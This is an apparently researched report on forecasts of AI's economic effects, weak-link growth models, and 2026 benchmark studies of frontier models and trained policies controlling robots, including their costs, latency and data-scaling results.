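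Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more interested in AI that improves itself. In the 2025 guide, they explained that they had barely discussed it because no improvement in an AI's design would remove obstacles outside it. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. The 2026 essay describes plans to measure progress towards self-improvement regularly. In the first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. If they are right, AI will take over jobs unevenly, since most jobs contain both kinds of task.

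### How each side answers the other

The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Neither thinks a data centre full of AI scientists would transform the world by itself. Erdil and Barnett advise people to plan for AI taking over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do nearly all the work in a firm.

Erdil and Barnett argue that the reward for automating labour is enormous because labour is the economy's largest expense. A firm that has automated nine steps out of ten has a strong reason to automate the tenth, and if it hesitates, a new competitor can organise itself around AI from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that air traffic control has not been modernised despite the large rewards for doing so. A new law firm would still have to use the same courts and follow the same rules of evidence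 as an old one, however good its AI model was.

They also warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but those people may hardly use it. However, one of their own examples shows that an obstacle to use can disappear quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. Picking a model from a menu is a much smaller obstacle than malpractice law, but agents that work through a firm's existing software might remove many small obstacles like it.

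The disagreement also affects how much time people would have to keep AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain in charge, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses to change public opinion well before AI transforms the economy. This would give governments a warning, but by then firms might depend on the systems governments wanted to restrain.

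### Why automating office work might not be enough

Growth economists can estimate how much the remaining human work matters. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a laboratory where research consists of summarising papers and moving fluids into test tubes. If AI makes the summaries instant, the laboratory can still produce results only as fast as somebody fills the tubes.

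A small model shows the same effect for a whole economy. Let A be the amount of office work, B the amount of physical work, and Y total output:

Y = (0.5/A + 0.5/B)^-1

Half the workers start in offices and half in physical jobs, with units chosen so that A, B and Y all start at 1. If AI makes office work ten times as plentiful, Y rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If office work becomes unlimited and the former office workers do nothing else, the term 0.5/A disappears and output only doubles, to Y = 2.

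If they all move to physical jobs and are as good at them as the people already there, B doubles to 2 and output reaches 4. But this can happen only once. After that, Y is 2 times B, so further improvements in office work don't raise output. Growth then requires more physical work, from more people, better tools or robots.

Robots also become more valuable. At the start, 10% more physical work would have raised output by less than 5%, but once office work is unlimited, the same increase raises output by 10%. If wages reflect what one more worker adds, each person doing physical work in this economy earns four times as much as before, which would give companies a strong reason to build robots.

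### How easily one kind of work replaces another

These results depend on how well the economy can manage with a lot of one kind of work and little of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The general version of the example is:

Y = (0.5·A^r + 0.5·B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The first version has a σ of 0.5. When σ is below 1, unlimited office work multiplies output by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) if workers stay where they are, and by twice that if they all move. When σ is 1 or more, output can grow without limit.

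| σ | Office work rises tenfold, workers stay | Office work unlimited, workers stay | Office work unlimited, all workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit | no limit |

With a σ of 0.3, a tenfold increase in office work brings nearly all the possible benefit. With a σ of 0.75, the maximum benefit is much larger, but approaching it takes far more office work. A thousandfold increase would raise output about sixfold.

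In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use 0.3 in a much more detailed model. They call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". They rely partly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of these found an average of 0.3, while more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits, because the estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks. They also point out that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

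None of this directly measures how well office work can replace physical work. Sometimes it clearly can, as when a better delivery schedule saves driving or a better design saves repairs. It can replace much less of other jobs, such as lifting a patient out of bed. Over many years, firms would also redesign products and workplaces around whatever became cheap, so office work may replace physical work better in the long run than the studies suggest.

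Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of US output. If AI did all of it with unlimited productivity and nothing else changed, their formula gives a one-time output gain of about 19% with a σ of 0.3. With a σ of 0.75, output would more than triple. Their other examples of work people may keep doing for decades include rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Such work could limit growth even after AI had mastered almost everything else. By the same formula, with a σ of 0.3, output would reach only about 3.6 times its starting level if AI did 95% of all tasks with unlimited productivity and people's work on the rest did not change.

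### What the weak links imply for growth

The weak-links argument does not rule out very fast growth. Jones and Tonetti find that most past productivity growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). These findings are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, machines in private business could have improved by as little as 0.1 percentage points a year more than people, instead of 3.6.

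They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the simulation shows how much the outcome depends on whether any essential task still needs people. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses a related essay by Jones, emphasises the slow start.

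Critics think the simulations leave out the most important responses to a bottleneck. Coey notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, inventors would concentrate on whatever was holding production back, because that would be most profitable. The model also has no separate category for ideas that improve AI, so it cannot represent AI speeding up its own development. Both omissions make the simulated growth slower, though an incentive to build a capable robot hand doesn't guarantee that anyone can build one soon.

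Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to different expectations about robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as people by around 2030, and therefore predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040. In the worked example, this means assuming that B will soon be as easy to expand as A. Someone who accepts Jones and Tonetti's economics could still reach this forecast if they were much more optimistic about robots.

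AI could be dangerous even if economic growth stays slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the dangers, because an economy needs nearly all its links to work while an attacker needs to break only one. For example, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system long before AI can do physical work such as repairing a roof.

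### Putting investment into the model

The worked example takes the amount of AI as given, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy, includes the investment that pays for it. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and provides more digital workers for each. These workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Erdil and Barnett's forecast relies on the same feedback loop, but GATE also includes constraints that slow it, such as the cost of expanding production quickly, limits on energy and a fixed supply of land or other natural resources.

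GATE lets users assume either that all workers whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks, or that they all leave work for good. In the small example, output quadrupled under the first assumption and doubled under the second. Real workers would fall somewhere in between, since a 55-year-old accountant, for example, will not easily become an electrician.

GATE's results depend heavily on what the user assumes. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes it as having more than forty parameters. In GATE's standard version, an imaginary planner chooses investments for the benefit of everyone and knows in advance how well they will pay off. Real investors have to guess and may build too little or too much. An optional setting adds some of this uncertainty.

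GATE also does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so it cannot show what would happen if agents took over office work many years before robots could do physical work. In that case, the first rounds of investment might pay very well, but each further round of office agents would add less to output. Erdil and Barnett's loop could keep accelerating only if companies could also add physical labor quickly and cheaply.

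## Can a general-purpose model control a robot?

Physical work would be much easier to expand if robots could run on the same models that already do office work. In 2026, several research groups tested this by giving frontier models a camera view and a way to send commands to a robot. In July, the best model completed about one task in twenty when it controlled a robot arm by itself. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could reliably pick up rigid objects and put them down, even on real robots that nobody had trained it to use. But it was extremely slow and did badly at tasks that depended on careful contact or balance.

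### Anthropic's tests on many kinds of robot

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from five developers, mostly in simulation. A model could choose a robot's movements or motor forces directly, write a Python program to choose them, train a new policy by trial and error, or direct an already trained policy.

In the direct arm test, each model had 200 attempts at kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. It received images, along with readings from force sensors in the gripper, and chose one movement at a time. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of their attempts. Newer models generally got further before failing, but one bad grasp could still ruin an attempt.

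Much of the difficulty was working out where things were. In a follow-up on ten of the tasks, the researchers put a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move this cursor to look up what object was under it and how far away that object was. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts, up from 3. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects hardly helped, although they contained similar information. A test without the cursor would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

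The models also did far better when they supervised a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. But on the standard tasks, MolmoAct did worse under every language model's supervision than it did alone. Mythos Preview lowered its results more than two older Claude models did, because it overrode too many good proposals. Supervision helped only on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone. Several language models managed some of these, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

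Legged robots were harder to control. The researchers paused the simulator while a model generated its answer, so that a slow answer could not cause a fall, but no model ever got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Several models wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds.

The researchers also let models steer a real four-legged robot while a ready-made policy moved its legs. They asked each model to complete one loop of the office corridors using only the camera, and every model failed with every harness they tried. Some steered the robot past a turning, and others turned it too far and sent it back the way it had come. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a small bin as out of the way because it appeared to the left of a mark on the screen. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. The researchers ran only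 a few real trials, but the corridor failures are informative because the robot had no trouble walking and the models still could not keep track of where it was.

### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

GPT-6 Astra did much better a few months later. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting, camera angle and wording of the collection that Anthropic's kitchen tasks came from. With demonstrations in its prompt, Astra succeeded in 83.5% of 400 attempts. In a smaller comparison on five difficult tasks, it succeeded in 64% of attempts without demonstrations. The harness also differed from Anthropic's, so the newer model may not explain the whole improvement.

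The robotics company Galbot compared direct and hybrid control in more detail in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). It chose ten tasks from RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and ran each task five times with each method. When Astra controlled the arms directly, it completed 13 of 50 attempts (26%). The hybrid version, in which Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy proposed movements and Astra accepted or replaced them, completed 24 of 50 (48%).

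By comparison, π0.5 alone has a published success rate of about 16% once the results are reweighted to match the ten tasks. About 86% of the movement steps in the hybrid runs came directly from π0.5, so corrections to a small share of steps seem to have tripled its success rate. But this comparison is biased in Astra's favor because Galbot deliberately chose six of the ten tasks from those on which π0.5 had done worst. Galbot also took π0.5's results from other people's runs. The comparison between direct and hybrid control is more reliable because both started from identical scenes.

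Astra and the policy were good at different things. On RoboDojo's 100-point scale, which gives partial credit, Astra alone scored 100 for sorting objects into categories and the hybrid scored 71. But the hybrid did better than Astra alone at building a tower (64 to 12) and folding clothes (100 to 40).

A general-purpose model can do worse with a trained policy's help than without it. Galbot used ten tasks from RoboLab, another simulated benchmark. The tasks mostly involved moving rigid objects with one arm, and the policies had not been trained on them. Astra completed 49 of 50 attempts directly and 46 with help from π0.5, while π0.5 alone completed 18. In tests with a wheeled robot in a simulated kitchen, some tasks combined several steps in ways that were not in the policy's training. Astra completed 14 of 25 attempts at these tasks directly and 9 with the policy's help, while the policy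 alone completed one.

### Hands, routes and legs

Robot hands with several fingers were much harder for Astra than simple grippers. On ten tasks with such hands, direct control scored an average of 17 out of 100 for partial progress. A π0.5 policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task scored 44, and the hybrid scored 62.

Galbot also placed an object in a simulated hand and asked Astra to keep it turning. A policy trained by trial and error for this one task kept a rectangular block close to the target angle 64% of the time, compared with 4% for Astra. Astra never dropped the block but turned it too slowly. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and move while the others support it, and Astra rarely changed its grip. When the task was to move a cylinder to a new position and turn it, the trained policy succeeded in all five attempts and Astra in none.

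Astra was much better at finding its way. It received one camera image at a time and chose either a short step forward or a 30-degree turn. It followed written directions to the right place on 46 of 50 routes through simulated buildings, while the best navigation policies in the comparison succeeded on 36. It also found a named type of object in 41 of 50 searches, though often after long detours. However, keeping track of position was easier than in the failed attempts in Anthropic's corridors, because the simulated robot turned by exactly the requested angle and Astra had written directions to follow.

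For the walking test, Astra had to describe the movement of a humanoid's whole body, which took 1,625 mutually consistent numbers for each half-second of motion. It failed to finish an obstacle course in five attempts, although it could read notes on its earlier failures. In the last attempt, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds and travelled 3.8 metres. A specialised walking system called PASSAGE finished the course in 13 seconds. When a ready-made controller kept the robot balanced and coordinated its body, leaving Astra to decide where to go and what to grasp, Astra succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts at tasks such as bending down to pick something up.

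### Why scores on one benchmark run from 16% to 82%

The highest published score for Astra on RoboDojo, 81.9% success, is far above Galbot's. The Joint Research Team (2026) reported it in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* after making two large changes to the usual procedure.

Before the test, the team gave Astra the benchmark's training demonstrations. Astra used them to prepare a package of instructions, example movements, pictures and small programs for each task. The package did not change during the test. This use of in-context learning seems fair, since trained policies learn from the same demonstrations.

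Second, the team allowed up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. This roughly tripled the success rate, because Astra could detect a failed grasp and try again. About three-quarters of the attempts that were unfinished at the normal limit succeeded with more steps. The 81.9% figure is therefore a poor basis for comparison with policies that had only the normal number of steps. With the higher limit, the average attempt took more than three hours.

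In a separate comparison by the same team, Astra's success rate varied widely with the harness. Astra succeeded in 15.6% of attempts with plain direct control, but only 9.7% when it had to specify joint angles instead of where the gripper should go. It succeeded in 29.7% with the study package, and in 54.2% with the package and π0.5 combined.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, investigated which changes to a harness are worth making. They started from RoboDojo's official harness, with which Astra had completed 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, then tested one design after another on 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks. They measured partial progress on the 100-point scale.

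The official harness discarded all but the two latest sets of images and let each movement finish before Astra could look again. Astra therefore could not interrupt the wild swings across the table that the path-planning software occasionally produced. Wang and colleagues first kept all the images and stopped every movement after about 0.8 seconds. These simple changes raised the score from 29.7 to 38.0. They later added gripper readings and depth estimates made from ordinary camera images, let Astra run code to calculate positions in three dimensions, and removed a limit on the number of decisions. With the same model and no robot policy, the score reached 50.3 and 43.3% of attempts succeeded.

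Unlike the Joint Research Team, Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit from demonstrations. They gave Astra much less material, such as a single visual demonstration or a written record of one set of movements. The Joint Research Team's package drew on a task's training data and included programs that turned that data into new movements, and this may explain the different results.

| Study | What Astra had | Success on RoboDojo |
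|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Team | Plain direct control | 15.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | The official harness | 22.5% |
| Galbot Team | Direct control on ten chosen tasks | 26% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Demonstrations | 26.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | All past images, short movements, depth and code | 43.3% |
| Galbot Team | Help from π0.5 on ten chosen tasks | 48% |
| Joint Research Team | Demonstrations and help from π0.5 | 54.2% |
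| Joint Research Team | Demonstrations and up to ten times the steps | 81.9% |

The 22.5% figure is the best estimate of what Astra does under the benchmark's standard conditions, since it covers every task and by far the most attempts. The 81.9% figure is closer to what Astra can do when time is unlimited and mistakes have few consequences. Galbot's 98% on RoboLab may reflect an unusually easy set of ten tasks, since the Joint Research Team also ran that benchmark and described Astra's success as only "moderate".

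### Knowing what to do and managing to do it

Across these studies, Astra usually interpreted the task correctly even when it failed. Zhou and colleagues sorted 164 tasks from five benchmarks by what they required. Astra succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that required interpreting instructions or rules, such as completing an equation or choosing a move in tic-tac-toe, but in only 36% of attempts at tasks that required precision.

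Those averages exaggerate the difference. Nearly half of the precision attempts came from one difficult benchmark with humanoid hands, which had no attempts in the other category. Without it, the success rate on precision tasks would be about 51%. But the difference also appears within single benchmarks. On RoboDojo, for example, Astra succeeded in 31% of attempts that tested understanding and 16% of those that tested precision.

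Zhou and colleagues then designed tasks with obvious goals but awkward movements, such as turning a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening or standing a book in a slot. Astra completed 4 of 36. With demonstrations in the prompt it completed 18, so some of what it had lacked was knowledge of how to move, which a prompt could supply.

Touch also helped Astra on five tasks that depended on contact. It succeeded in 14% of attempts with cameras alone, 30% with images from touch sensors added, and 50% when the measured forces were also added as text. This supports Brooks's claim that cameras miss something important. It also suggests that a general model can use touch readings without first learning from a huge collection of them, although half of the attempts still failed.

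Astra often failed to detect whether it had succeeded. In one of the Joint Research Team's tests, which was to hang a mug on a peg, the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image. Astra therefore classified the mug as hanging, but the mug ended up on the table. In another test, Astra assembled four puzzle pieces almost correctly, then pulled them apart while trying to close the last gaps. It detected that the puzzle was unfinished but couldn't identify what was still wrong.

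This weakness limits Astra's ability to correct errors, which is otherwise one of its strengths. It can usually see that a gripper is empty and try a different approach, but it is less likely to notice that an egg is lying on its side or that a carton still rests partly on the table. Longer tasks also require it to remember what it has changed. In a simulated flat, Astra opened a refrigerator to put away some milk, then began carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for almost eight minutes.

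### Tests on real robots

The Joint Research Team also tried Astra on eight real robot configurations, including single arms, a two-armed robot, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Astra received no demonstrations and normally had an hour for each attempt. People supplied written information such as joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes advice on where to grip an object.

| Task on real robots | Successes |
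|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

The first and last results match the simulations well, in which Astra was reliable with rigid objects and poor at precise contact. Astra sometimes needed human help. On a robot with two dexterous hands, it failed all three attempts to grasp an object, but succeeded in three out of three after people wrote scripts for the basic hand movements.

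Astra may have an advantage over policies trained by imitation, as one of its successes suggests. A two-armed robot had to put a flower into a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the flower had no view of the vase's opening. Astra moved the other arm until that arm's camera had a clear view, and then inserted the flower. Human operators rarely record such a movement because they can look at the vase directly, so a policy trained on their recordings has little chance to learn it.

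The extra attempts that raised the RoboDojo score so much are harder to allow on real machines. When a gripper pressed too hard on a table, the robot's safety system stopped it, which usually ended the trial. Repeated grasping heated one hand to 62°C, and both attempts to collect flowers with another robot ended when its torso overheated.

One demonstration can replace some of those attempts. Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on five tasks with a real two-armed robot, five times each. Astra completed 10 of 25 attempts without a demonstration and 20 of 25 after seeing one demonstration of a similar task. It always completed the simple pick-and-place task. The demonstration helped most with picking up a mango that was too long to grip lengthwise and with pouring objects out of a cup. The sample is small. The robot also knocked over a shelf while rearranging fruit and vegetables on it.

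Trained policies also struggle with unfamiliar tasks. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 further on their own robot, but it succeeded only 6.2% of the time on new real-world tasks. Adding software that picked out the relevant part of a demonstration at each stage raised the success rate to 23.8%. The tasks and robots differ too much for a direct comparison with Astra, but these results make it less likely that Astra fails on new tasks only because it lacks robot training.

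### Putting a large general model inside a policy

A robot can also benefit from a large general model without waiting for it to reason in text. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing ScaleVLA's DeepSeek backbone with backbones of 2 to 32 billion parameters, all with the same action head design.

As noted earlier, the largest backbone did better with 10 demonstrations per task than a small one did with 50, but those tasks mainly tested whether the robot understood the goal. On tasks that required several steps in a row, the largest backbone reached 75.0% with 10 demonstrations, while the small one reached 82.4% with 50. A large general model can therefore reduce the need for robot data, but by less on longer tasks.

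Results are also uneven among models below 552 billion parameters. The table gives success rates on three harder simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects or surroundings after training, RoboCasa uses unfamiliar kitchens, and DexJoCo requires two dexterous hands.

| Backbone | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations | DexJoCo, everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion | 29.3% | 45.2% | 22.1% |
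| Cosmos, 2 billion | 23.3% | 42.8% | 20.7% |
| Cosmos, 8 billion | 31.3% | 45.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 22.8% | 43.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek, 552 billion | 45.1% | 54.9% | 24.4% |

Size is probably not the main cause of the improvement. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters does worse than the one with 2 billion on two of the three benchmarks and about the same on the third. The improvement appears only with the DeepSeek model, which differs from the others in its training and internal design as well as its size. It also received 568 tokens for each observation in RoboCasa, compared with 212 for the smaller models, so it may have had more detail about the scene.

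Some evidence favours larger models. When Yu and colleagues replaced the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model with the 8-billion-parameter one, success on the set that tests understanding rose from 39% to 61%, with five demonstrations per task. But the 32-billion-parameter Cosmos model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one. A fairer test would compare small and very large models from the same family, trained on the same data and given the same images.

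The real charger test has similar limits. ScaleVLA succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the smallest backbone in 4, but if the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The backbone from π0.5, which is small but had already learned from a large amount of robot data, succeeded in 8 of 10. When the researchers moved the charger or the socket to less familiar positions, ScaleVLA succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, π0.5's backbone in 7 and the smallest in 5. Training on robot data may therefore achieve nearly as much as using an enormous general model.

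When the charger was in its usual position, every failure happened while the robot was inserting the plug, so the policies differed in how well they handled precise contact, not in how well they interpreted the task. The small and large policies also had similar errors when predicting recorded movements, so, as in Cowling's experiments, prediction error did not show which would work better on the robot.

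### How long the robot has to wait

A general-purpose model may choose good movements but still be too slow to control a robot. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced in real time requires about 83 decisions a second. The language models they tested made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second without reasoning first, so they would need to be 200 to 400 times faster.

| System | Time per decision |
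|---|---|
| Needed to balance a legged robot | 0.012 seconds |
| PASSAGE planning a humanoid's walk | 0.08 seconds |
| ScaleVLA, one chunk of movements in simulation | 0.216 seconds |
| ScaleVLA, one chunk on the real robot | 0.384 seconds |
| Anthropic's tested language models, without reasoning | 2.5 to 5 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra directing a humanoid's walk | 40 seconds |

Astra took 40 seconds per call, so it needed nearly three hours to direct 30 seconds of walking. This was possible only because the simulator paused during each call. ScaleVLA avoids most of this delay by producing movements in chunks. With eight movements per chunk and a delay of 0.216 seconds per chunk, it can produce about 37 movements a second. But the robot would respond to a new image only about five times a second, which is too slow to catch a fall.

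A tabletop robot arm can usually wait while the model controlling it thinks, but in other settings the surroundings may change in the meantime. In the Joint Research Team's simulated flat, time kept passing while Astra was thinking. Astra watched an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. By the time Astra had turned it off, about 90 seconds had passed and the egg was charred. On a real humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and one attempt to move an object took more than an hour.

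### What the computing costs

Controlling a robot this way uses many tokens. Galbot's 50 direct attempts on RoboDojo used 1.13 billion tokens, and its 50 hybrid attempts used 625 million. About 97 to 98% of these tokens were repeated input, because the harness sent the history of the attempt again with every request.

Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount for repeated input (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At those prices, ignoring a small surcharge for storing input, a direct attempt cost about $29 and a hybrid attempt about $17. Because many attempts failed, each success cost about $111 with direct control and $35 with the hybrid. Wang and colleagues' best harness cost at least $12.53 per attempt, or about $29 per success.

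A person paid $20 an hour could do many such tasks for well under a dollar. But if the price of AI keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured, a success that costs $35 now would cost less than $3 in a year, and price may no longer be the main obstacle. Cheaper tokens would not by themselves make the model faster, and tasks like walking or catching a falling object would still depend on speed.

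A model could avoid some of the delay by writing a program in advance, since a program can react in a fraction of a second. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis previewed tests on real robot arms in its laboratory, and in November it added tests in which models control a simulated humanoid. In the November tests, a model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times. It must then do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

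Practice has helped models with short, familiar sequences of actions. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to plan a robot's whole route through a corridor in advance, and Mythos Preview did well after seeing a single example. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even with twenty practice runs.

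## Do robot models improve predictably with more robot data?

A trained robot policy responds far faster than GPT-6 Astra, so it matters a lot how much such policies improve as companies collect more data. In 2024, Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson combined the results of 327 papers and found that robot models improved roughly along power laws as data, parameters and computing power grew, and faster than language models did. But the papers covered many robots and tasks, which makes a combined estimate hard to interpret. Since late 2025, several teams have run a cleaner test by training one design on different amounts of data.

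Most of these teams pretrain a model on a large and varied collection of recordings, then fine-tune it on a smaller set that covers particular tasks or a particular robot. They enlarge the pretraining set, keep the fine-tuning set the same, and measure the action error, which is the difference between the movement the model predicts and the movement in a recording it has not seen. Some also count successes on real robots, which takes longer but is closer to what a customer would care about.

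### Generalist's power law

The first such result from a very large dataset came in November 2025, in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. The company pretrained models on different portions of 270,000 hours of recordings, then fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. For a given set of tasks, the action error L followed a power law:

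L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, D_c is a constant, and α sets how quickly the error falls. Generalist's text gives no value for α, so readers cannot work out how much data a given improvement would take. The formula also lacks the floor, E, used in the usual formula for language. It should have one, because two people rarely do a task with exactly the same movements.

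Generalist also found that a model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company calls this a "phase transition", but three sizes are too few to show whether the change is sudden or where between 1 and 6 billion it happens.

In Generalist's blind comparisons on real robots, models with more pretraining also succeeded more often after training on only 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, up to 99% success on some tasks, needed all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data, so pretraining had not yet made task data unnecessary.

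Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, describes a successor that needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. By then the company had more than 500,000 hours of recordings.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are good evidence that pretraining helps, since they compare the GEN-0 design with and without it. The last column is weak evidence about the effect of more data, because the dataset had only about doubled and Generalist had also changed its pretraining method, let the robots learn from their own attempts, and altered how the model runs. The company acknowledges that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, so these three are among its better results.

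Generalist also explained that neither model's pretraining included any robot data. The pretraining data came from people wearing inexpensive recording devices. The 270,000 hours compared with Goldberg's data gap are therefore human recordings, not teleoperation. This helps the companies' case, because human recordings are cheaper.

### Counting successes on real robots

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, measured success directly. They pretrained LingBot-VLA on different amounts of teleoperation data, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, collected on nine kinds of two-armed robot. Success on 25 real tasks rose steadily with more data and showed no sign of levelling off. The trend was similar on each of the three robots they tested. They call this a scaling law but give no formula.

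A robot model's success rate can keep rising with more data and still be low. On the full set of 100 tasks, the finished LingBot-VLA model succeeded in about 17% of trials, even after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations of each task on each robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 13%. On a simulated benchmark, LingBot-VLA succeeded in more than 86% of attempts. The tasks differ, but anyone who looked only at the simulated result would expect a far more capable robot.

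*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a much larger dataset, with more than 100,000 hours of data that people recorded with hand-held grippers in homes, shops, offices and factories. A vision-language model wrote a description of every clip in about two weeks, which would have been impractical for people to do. Michael hoped that general models would make robot training cheaper, and this is a modest example.

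The company measured scaling on only about 20,000 of those hours, because it lacked the computing power to repeat the full training several times. It pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. Action error fell as the dataset grew, and the model began to memorise its training data when trained on the two smallest datasets. The company then fine-tuned each version in the same way and tested it on four chores, such as putting away shoes and packing a bag. Its training had included these chores, but not the rooms or objects used in the tests.

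| Pretraining on recorded movements | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

This is the most direct test so far of whether robots get better in unfamiliar places with more data, and the results support the data companies. The comparison is also fair, because the version without recorded movements still started from a capable vision-language model.

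The paper doesn't fit a formula to these success rates, but we can estimate a rough one. Failures fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew eightfold, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.30. This curve gives a 31% failure rate at 10,000 hours, which matches the measured rate. If this trend continued, 100,000 hours of data would bring about 85% success. Reaching 99% would take roughly 800 million hours, close to the 876 million in Goldberg's comparison.

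However, a curve that never rises above 90% success fits the same measurements to within one percentage point. It predicts about 83% success at 100,000 hours, so the two curves hardly differ over the range that Xiaomi could test next. A 90% limit would still matter a lot to anyone hoping to sell a reliable household robot.

Model size mattered less than data. With 20,000 hours of pretraining, the success rate was 61% for the smallest model (2.6 billion parameters), 75% for the next (5.1 billion) and 79% for the largest (10.5 billion), with no sudden threshold. This need not contradict Generalist's result, because its small model was trained on far more data.

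Xiaomi's model, pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of hand movements, completed 13.9% of attempts on the RoboDojo benchmark, twice π0.5's rate. But GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% using the official harness and no robot policy.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure made the boldest claim about robots working in unfamiliar places, an ability its chief executive called "the holy grail for robotics" (Adcock, 2026). In September 2026, the company rented 30 homes near San Francisco and sent in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5.

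Figure pretrained the model on Index, its dataset of human behaviour, and then fine-tuned it for three chores with data from other places. Figure calls the test "zero-shot", but Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房* explains that only the homes and objects were new, not the chores. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person having to step in for safety. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law* (2026) reports the results and the criticism that followed the announcement.

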